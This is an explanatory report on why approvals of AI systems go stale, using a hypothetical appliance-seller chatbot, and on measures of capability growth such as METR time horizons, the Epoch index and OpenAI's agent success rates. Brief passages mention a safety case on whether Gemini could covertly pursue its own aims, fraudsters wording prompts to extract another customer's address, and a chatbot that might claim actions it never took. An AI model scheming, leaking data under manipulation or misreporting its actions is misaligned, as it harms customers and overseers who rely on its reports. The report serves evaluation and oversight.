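# Re-evaluating how AI is developed, tested and deployed as capabilities advance

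## What has to be re-evaluated, and by whom

Re-evaluating an AI system means checking whether an earlier judgement about it still holds, and changing the practice if it does not. The judgement may concern what the system can do, how safe it is, or where people may use it. Older safety-critical industries also re-evaluate their systems, but less often. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power usually validate a system against fixed requirements, after which the case for its safety largely stands until the next design change or certification cycle. AI systems have no such stable period, because the most capable models improve within months, suppliers can change them without asking their customers, and some abilities and faults come to light only after training.

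### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

People often use *model* and *system* interchangeably. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions, and found that the boundary between the two was often ambiguous. They propose a workable distinction, in which a model consists of an architecture (a mathematical structure) and parameters (numbers set during training), and a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, classify GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Anyone responsible for what a system does should also count its instructions, data sources,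 permissions and the people who oversee it, since a change in any of these can change the outcome.

A developer is an organisation that trains a model. A deployer puts an AI system to use, usually one built on a model that someone else trained. The EU's AI Act divides the roles a little differently. Under *Article 3*, a firm that builds an assistant on a model bought from another company, and puts it into service under its own name, is a "provider" of that system as well as its deployer.

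Who is to blame for an AI's behaviour can depend on whether the fault lies in the model or in the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court found fault with the system rather than the underlying model, because the components around the model had drawn out the behaviour.

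### An assistant approved in January

In January, a hypothetical company that sells kitchen appliances online approves an assistant to answer customers' questions in a chat window. The company rents the assistant's underlying model from a developer. The assistant can read the returns policy and look up orders, but it cannot change orders or pay out money. It works during office hours, and two staff members read a sample of its conversations each day.

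Before approving it, the company looked at the model's published benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so it can be used to compare models. An evaluation is the wider activity of finding out what a model or system does, and may include benchmarks, attempts to get round the safeguards, or trials with real users. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government evaluators in nine countries and the EU, instead uses "evaluation" for any set of tasks that testers give a model, but notes that others keep the word for the whole activity.

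Re-evaluation can reasonably start with benchmark scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, to deployers as well as developers. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short, but says they cannot meet every objective.

The scores leave out everything the company added. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives an example close to the appliance seller's case: a general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot with the same fault may invent a refund policy. An assistant with more power may pay the wrong refund, or tell a customer that it has done something it has not. Testers therefore have to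 access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that results from tests before release often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, because the tests miss the complexity of real work.

So the company tested the complete assistant on 400 questions from past customers. Its answers about deliveries and returns were good, but it was wrong in one case out of nine about whether a particular customer was owed a refund. The company approved it for answering questions and barred it from refund decisions.

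### What the approval took for granted

Although nobody wrote this down, that approval applied only to this model, in this use, with these safeguards, under the conditions that existed in January.

Safety engineers write safety cases, which Lee and colleagues define as structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose and operating context. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out what the description of the system should contain: what is inside its boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change over the period the claim covers. In the paper's worked example, a firm called RobotCorp runs a coding agent on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as configured, but not for the things it relies on: the underlying agent as supplied,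 the internet, its own corporate functions and the law.

Even specialists can leave it unclear what a safety argument covers and how long it holds. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They could not tell whether "model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted a justified period of validity and a statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument, because it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the developer was working to improve. The reviewers praised the document as unusually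 explicit for the field, and it may have been a research exercise that no deployment decision rested on. Even so, an ordinary company's approval probably defines its scope less clearly than this document did.

By June all four of the appliance seller's assumptions have failed.

In March the sales department began running the assistant at night and at weekends, and customers started asking it whether a hob with cracked glass was safe to use. Nobody had changed the code. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* describes a very similar case. It treats a chatbot that answers simple questions in business hours, when staff can monitor it, as a low-risk use, with risks that expand if the chatbot runs around the clock without human oversight and takes more complex questions. Deployers can find out about such shifts in use if they look. UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating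 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) describes how the team behind Assist, a generative AI tool for government communicators, used surveys, interviews and anonymised samples of prompts to learn what people were doing with it. Many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans, so the team could check whether the tool did those tasks well.

In April the developer released a new version of the model under the same name without telling anyone, which is known as a silent update. Lee and colleagues list updates outside the owner's control as one reason older assurance methods fall short for AI, since the owner can no longer assume that the approved configuration stays unchanged. The new version applies long policy documents more accurately, but it is also more likely to offer an annoyed customer a discount.

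Then the safeguards weakened. One of the two people who read conversations changed jobs in May, and the other now skims. According to UK Government Communications, human oversight works only where the reviewer has relevant expertise, adequate time and the authority to challenge what the tool produces. The remaining reviewer no longer has adequate time, although the written procedure has not changed. Meanwhile, a contractor fixing something else gave the assistant permission to cancel orders.

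The remaining problems arose from changes in the outside world, without any change to the assistant. A new consumer law lengthened the period for returning goods, but the policy document that the assistant reads still gives the old one. Fraudsters have also found wording that gets the assistant to disclose another customer's address.

Some of these changes look tolerable on their own. A model that is quick to make promises does limited harm while someone reads the conversations and the system can't take actions. But when the same model runs at night with permission to cancel orders and nobody reading the conversations, it is part of a system that the January tests didn't cover.

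### Who is in a position to notice

Nearly all of these changes were known to someone, but no one knew about all of them. The developer knew about the new version, the sales department about the longer hours, the contractor about the permission, and the company's lawyer about the returns law. A developer can keep retesting its model without learning that an appliance seller now answers safety questions at midnight. The deployer has to re-evaluate how the model is used, and it needs the developer to report changes that the deployer cannot see.

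In its guidance, the Australian Government asks organisations to document who is accountable across the whole supply chain (model developer, system developer and deployer). It also asks them to get written authorisation, with reasons, from the person accountable for each system before it goes live. They are to revisit the risk assessment periodically, and also whenever the system or its use changes significantly or new risks appear. The written reasons matter because without them, the person who reviews the assistant in June can't know that the January decision depended on two readers and office hours.

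Re-evaluation doesn't have to take much work. The Assist team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight to review risks, and each member is responsible for one category. The team began with more than 100 hypothetical risks, cut them to 33 priorities, and has since demoted some that did not materialise and added others that emerged. This is the team's own account, and it doesn't measure how many problems the routine caught, but it gives an idea of the work involved.

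### Development, testing and deployment

The review itself has to take in three practices, because each can go out of date while the others are still sound.

Development covers how people build the system and what AI does in building it. The software around a model tends to accumulate workarounds for the faults of whichever model its developers were using at the time. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes one from the company's own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up long tasks too early as it approached the limit of the text it could hold at once, so engineers added a mechanism that cleared that text and let the model start afresh. The next model they tried, Opus 4.5, didn't have this fault, so the mechanism was no longer needed. Anthropic has an interest in telling customers that its newer models need less support, but a deployer can check this by removing a workaround and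 rerunning the tests. Development also includes who, or what, writes changes to the system. If the appliance seller's contractor now has an AI coding agent write them, a rule set in January that one programmer reads every change may no longer be workable.

Testing covers what the company measures and how. None of its 400 questions concerns cracked hobs, and none requires the assistant to act, because in January it could not. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The International Network warns that without effective elicitation, a test can miss abilities that a model does not show under default settings. Testing also continues after release. The reasons NIST (2026) gives for measuring systems in use include confirming that they work as expected in real conditions and tracking unforeseen outputs and drift, the gradual change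 in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier results less reliable.

Deployment covers who may use the system, for what, and with what authority. Granting permission to cancel orders was a deployment decision, though the contractor treated it as a repair. A company that reviews only its software and test scores would miss that decision.

### Two errors of an outdated judgement

The obvious error is to continue a use that has become unsafe, as the appliance seller is doing with its night-time assistant. The company is also making the opposite error, which is to keep a restriction that may no longer be justified. It still bars the assistant from refund decisions because a different model failed a test in January. If the new version would get one refund case in a hundred wrong, while the staff who now handle refunds get three wrong and take four days, then customers are waiting longer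 for decisions that are more often wrong.

The second error is much harder to see. When a use goes wrong, it eventually leads to a complaint or a loss and somebody investigates, but a use the company forbids produces no incidents that would prompt anyone to review the ban. In its guidance, the Australian Government makes some allowance for this by telling organisations to weigh the consequences of not deploying a system alongside the risks of deploying it.

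The two errors are not always equally serious. Slow refunds annoy people, while a wrong answer about a cracked hob could lead to an injury, so a company may reasonably demand far stronger evidence before lifting some bans than others. Newer models are better on average, which is a good reason to rerun the refund cases but a poor reason to lift the ban without testing. The company should rerun the rest of its questions at the same time, because the update that improved the assistant's reading of the returns policy also made it offer discounts more freely.

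## How fast AI capabilities are advancing

How soon an approval like the appliance seller's goes out of date depends partly on how quickly models improve. Two organisations publish measures of that pace that cover several years and many developers. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that an AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before. On METR's latest figures, the length of software tasks that the best models succeed at 50% of the time grows about tenfold a year.

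### How METR measures a time horizon

A benchmark score of 62% means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the questions are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), proposed measuring models by their time horizon instead. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

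The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and achieving a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

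The researchers then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples (for attempts of one hour and four hours, it is two hours). For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable timings, so they estimated the length.

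Each model then attempted each task about eight times on its own, using software that gave it access to tools. Each run counted as a success or a failure.

The last step was to fit a logistic curve for each model. This is an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls from nearly 1 on very short tasks towards 0 on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

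Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p is the chance that the model completes it. Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8 on the same curve. The slope, β, determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

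Anyone who knows both horizons can work out the slope. A user of the online forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, and 25 minutes at 80%. With natural logarithms, the formula makes the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal to (h / t)^β. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so:

4 = (137 / 25)^β, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 5.48 ≈ 0.81

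Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by 2^(−0.81), or about 0.57. On a task twice as long as its horizon, its chance of success falls from 50% to 36%, and on an eight-hour task to about 26%. Because the decline is this gradual, GPT-5 sometimes completed a full day's work but also failed one time in five on tasks a person would finish in 25 minutes. On the same curve, its chance of success would reach 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

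GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, and newer ones may have somewhat different slopes. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts β between about 0.8 and 1. Differences in slope between individual models may be largely noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better by 11 of 12 measures.

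### What a horizon of two hours means

At its 50% time horizon, an AI tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR reports on its web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. All of an AI's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw at the fitted probability.

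On many tasks, running an unreliable model again will not help because the second attempt will fail like the first. It is more useful to find out which tasks the model can do.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

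### From seven months to 3.6

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of models released between the two lay close to a straight line, which means growth was roughly exponential. The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days), and the 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. However, o3 lay well above the line, a possible sign that growth was already speeding up.

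A doubling time of d months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/d) in a year. For seven months that is 2^1.71, or about 3.3 times.

METR revised its method in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* removed 15 tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and added 73, bringing the total to 228. It also more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The rate of growth on the new tasks depends heavily on where the trend begins:

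| Trend begins in | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the trend from 2019 uses the old estimates for them. The trends that begin in 2024 are based on the fewest models, and METR gives no margin of error for them, so the 17 is the least reliable number in the table.

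Changing the tasks alone made progress look faster. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

The new tasks soon became too easy as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast from 14 January, in which her middle guess for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded on nearly all the shorter tasks and there were few very long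 ones. Many of the human times for the very long tasks were also guesses, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31. By May, METR had put a notice on its chart that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

So METR needed harder tasks. In its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The update also covers more open-ended work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

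Time horizons have probably doubled every three to four and a half months in recent years, after a longer period in which they took about seven months to double. The difference between the seven-month and 3.6-month estimates doesn't show that the pace doubled between the two publications, because some of it comes from the choice of tasks and starting date. In January, METR had already found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which is shorter than 3.6 months (about 110 days).

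Comparing only the end points gives a similar result. METR puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at one hour. Going from one hour to 27 hours took 4.75 doublings in at most 21 months, so the average doubling took 4.4 months or less. This is a crude check, since the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

A working month is 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. The best models would reach that length in about a year and a half at the old rate, and in under ten months at the new one.

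### One score from many benchmarks

METR's tasks are few and expensive to make. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses mostly existing results from many benchmarks to statistically estimate a single capability score for each model.

A plain average of benchmark scores would not work, because models take different tests and some tests are far harder than others. Epoch AI uses item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university admission tests, which estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. A question is hard if even able candidates miss it, and a candidate is able if they answer hard questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a companion index of mathematics benchmarks:

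p = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that together best reproduce all the observed results. Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on one scale, as long as results from other models link the tests.

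This is nearly METR's formula, with ability in place of the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty in place of the logarithm of the task's length. METR gets difficulty from timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' successes and failures. Epoch AI can therefore include benchmarks on which nobody timed a person, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that the resulting score is harder to interpret.

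ECI points have no natural unit. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores all other models relative to those two. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% more capable, in any useful sense, than one that scores 150. Differences are easier to understand, since 20 points is the gap between the best model of mid-2024 and the best model a little over a year later.

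Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has the highest score so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score among reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024. The best score among earlier models rose by 6 points a year. A gain of 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take more than three years at the old rate and about 17 months at the new one.

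Fable 5.2 beat even the faster trend. Extended to early November, that trend reaches about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 was at the interval's upper edge. This might be the first sign of another speed-up, or it might be a result to expect occasionally when developers release a record-breaking model every couple of months. Bogaart and colleagues rightly call it just one data point.

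A gap of one or two points between models deserves little attention. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in one Epoch AI comparison and 166 in an October newsletter (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, partly to get better uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), and can now estimate how likely it is that one model is more capable than another. Under the new method, Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

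A model's overall score doesn't show what it is good at. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and scored 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. A company choosing a coding model by overall score would have bought the one that was weaker at software engineering.

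### Whether progress has sped up

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line does, so a good fit is poor evidence that progress is accelerating. In April 2026, Epoch AI used a harder test, comparing how well different curves predicted results that had not been used to fit them.

It ran the test on four metrics: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index from a benchmark called WeirdML V2. It took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line represented exponential growth and acceleration meant a shrinking doubling time. It fitted eight candidates to each metric. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and earlier ones. The other five were smooth curves of increasing steepness, from a line with a logarithmic term through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential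 to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

To validate the curves, the researchers fitted each one to the early models only, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors. They then added one observation at a time, refitting every curve and repeating the test until they reached the end of the data. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four different ways so that the results wouldn't depend on how they counted releases.

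Three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and the models before them gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier models. However, several of the other curves did about as well on individual metrics, and they imply quite different rates of future progress. The test supports the claim that progress sped up but doesn't establish the exact rate.

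It also can't isolate the cause, because the label "reasoning models" covers three changes that developers made within a few months. They began to use more computing power while models were answering, trained models more heavily with reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), and taught them to write out their reasoning.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions, indicating no acceleration. Epoch AI says this may be because developers have not focused their recent training on settings like this one, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It could also be that the benchmark covers only about a year of models from before the change, which may be too little data to detect acceleration.

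The most important caveat is that the three metrics that did accelerate draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both subjects, and a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. A burst of progress in these subjects could produce all three results, so they are less independent than they seem. A computer cannot check a reply to a worried customer with a cracked hob in the same way, so the appliance seller has no reason to assume that its assistant is improving at the rate shown in METR's chart.

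### Equal multiples are not equally hard

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. Using METR's own data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The data could then decide how human time translates into difficulty, with the one condition that longer tasks could not become easier:

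log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

In this formula, α is the AI's ability and f is the spline, which is the same for all the AIs. A second version of the model allows individual tasks, and whole families of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than their length suggests.

The spline was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take a person 20 minutes were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take three. An AI whose horizon grew from three minutes to 30 therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart.

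To test the new curves, the two statisticians divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted each group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both of their models beat the straight-line version on all 12, though most comparisons for individual AIs were too noisy to be conclusive. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, all the versions gave almost the same curves.

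The criticism undermines treating every tenfold step on the chart as the same amount of progress, and it makes the horizons of GPT-4 and its contemporaries doubtful. It does not undermine the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute, and their calculation does not use release dates. They also found that the time humans need for a task predicts its difficulty well across METR's tasks as a whole.

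A plot of the AIs' estimated abilities, with its scale stretched to match, lines up almost exactly with METR's chart of their time horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight-line method therefore seems to track ability closely, even in the range where its figures in minutes are misleading.

The trend on longer tasks is less certain. Beyond 30 hours, the spline could flatten again or steepen, and nothing in the present data indicates which. The data stop with the models of May 2026, before METR's new tasks. A rise from ten hours to 27 may be a larger or smaller achievement than a rise from one hour to 2.7.

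### Firm doubling times, loose horizons

Nguyen and Fithian took the human times as given. ErnestScribbler (2026) questioned those times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong on 29 November. METR treats the length of each task as a precisely known number, but that number may come from a handful of attempts, or from an estimate where nobody succeeded, and it excludes people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler added this uncertainty to the calculation.

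The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to METR's newest figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

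The contrast arises because an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the trend. If the recorded human completion times were all half their true length, correcting them would double every horizon, from GPT-2's to the latest. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move up without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues had made a similar point in 2025. An easy sample of tasks would raise all the models' horizons together, so they had more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

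The choice of people and tasks also affects time horizons measured outside METR's work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compares it with a formula in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two agree closely on which models are better and give horizons of the same order of magnitude. Even so, the paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because a different human baseline or family of tasks would change them.

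This uncertainty is serious for someone deciding whether to hand a model a two-day job, and a trial on the job itself is far more informative than the published horizon. It matters much less than one would expect when forecasting the date models will reach a given level. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, which at one doubling every 3.6 months moves the date by a little over four months.

ErnestScribbler names one bias that could affect METR's estimate of the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them faster than the people who did the easy tasks. The horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of older ones, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. Checking this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

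## How far the gains carry over to real work

METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index measure performance on tests, but part of the improvement has clearly reached finished work. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Engineers have also used AI agents to rewrite very large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The old version had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read.

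GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, the engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. In theoretical physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

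All of this work is much easier to check than to do. Mathematicians can verify a proof line by line, a rewritten program can be checked against the old one, and a well-defined calculation has one right answer. The stories about rewrites also can't show how often such projects fail, because people mostly write about the ones that worked.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports something closer to a success rate for the tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. An AI agent judges the outcome of each task, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which may make the agents look better than they are, since some of those tasks probably failed without anyone noticing.

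OpenAI updated its figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that take four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success also varies widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

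A spread that wide makes the overall trend hard to interpret, because researchers may now delegate different tasks than before. If they delegated only those two kinds, and monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI reported in September that monitoring was one of the uses that had grown notably since January. It also reported that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate.

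Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This is one sign of real improvement that doesn't depend on the classifier.

The unassisted success rate also leaves out much of what people and agents achieve together. In the six months before the September report, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. These results also come from unusually heavy users, and few deployers will spend as much as they do. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the bills of top researchers at $23,000 a day.

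### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting METR's chart, usually with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict such forecasts. He says benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can score, while real work is far messier.

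Naam compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time on benchmarks with the length implied by internal data from OpenAI and Google. He estimates the benchmark horizon by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If he instead uses the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Agents would therefore reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

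OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The formula METR uses to estimate horizons needs success rates for at least two task lengths. The rates for the two bands can be used if every task is assigned the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for one band and 5.7 hours for the other.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
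| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It also barely grew, which fits his claim that AI is improving much more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not very far from METR's 3.6. The gap between the METR and OpenAI horizons is also smaller at 50%, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's two and a quarter. The 80% figures in the table are also less reliable, because they rely on extrapolating to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands.

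One of the three objections Naam records is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, which somewhat weakens the case for the largest ratios. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, as Kwa and colleagues found in 2025, the best public model would manage roughly five to seven hours at 80%, about a quarter or less of Naam's 26.7. That would still be more than 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The error of up to 2.3 times that ErnestScribbler found possible in METR's horizons is also too small to close that gap.

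Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the 133 and the 177, which compare the best model from any company with two companies' internal results, but not the 33 and the 41, which compare like with like. Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, which Naam calls irresponsible.

The third is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, or an analysis of data that no one recorded. METR removes broken tasks from its collection, but nobody does that for a researcher's requests. If 15% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated were impossible, the agents' October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would be about half an hour instead of 16 minutes, which would narrow the gap by only a factor of two.

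METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take a person. If those estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the same tasks would take longer by METR's measure, and the true gap would be smaller.

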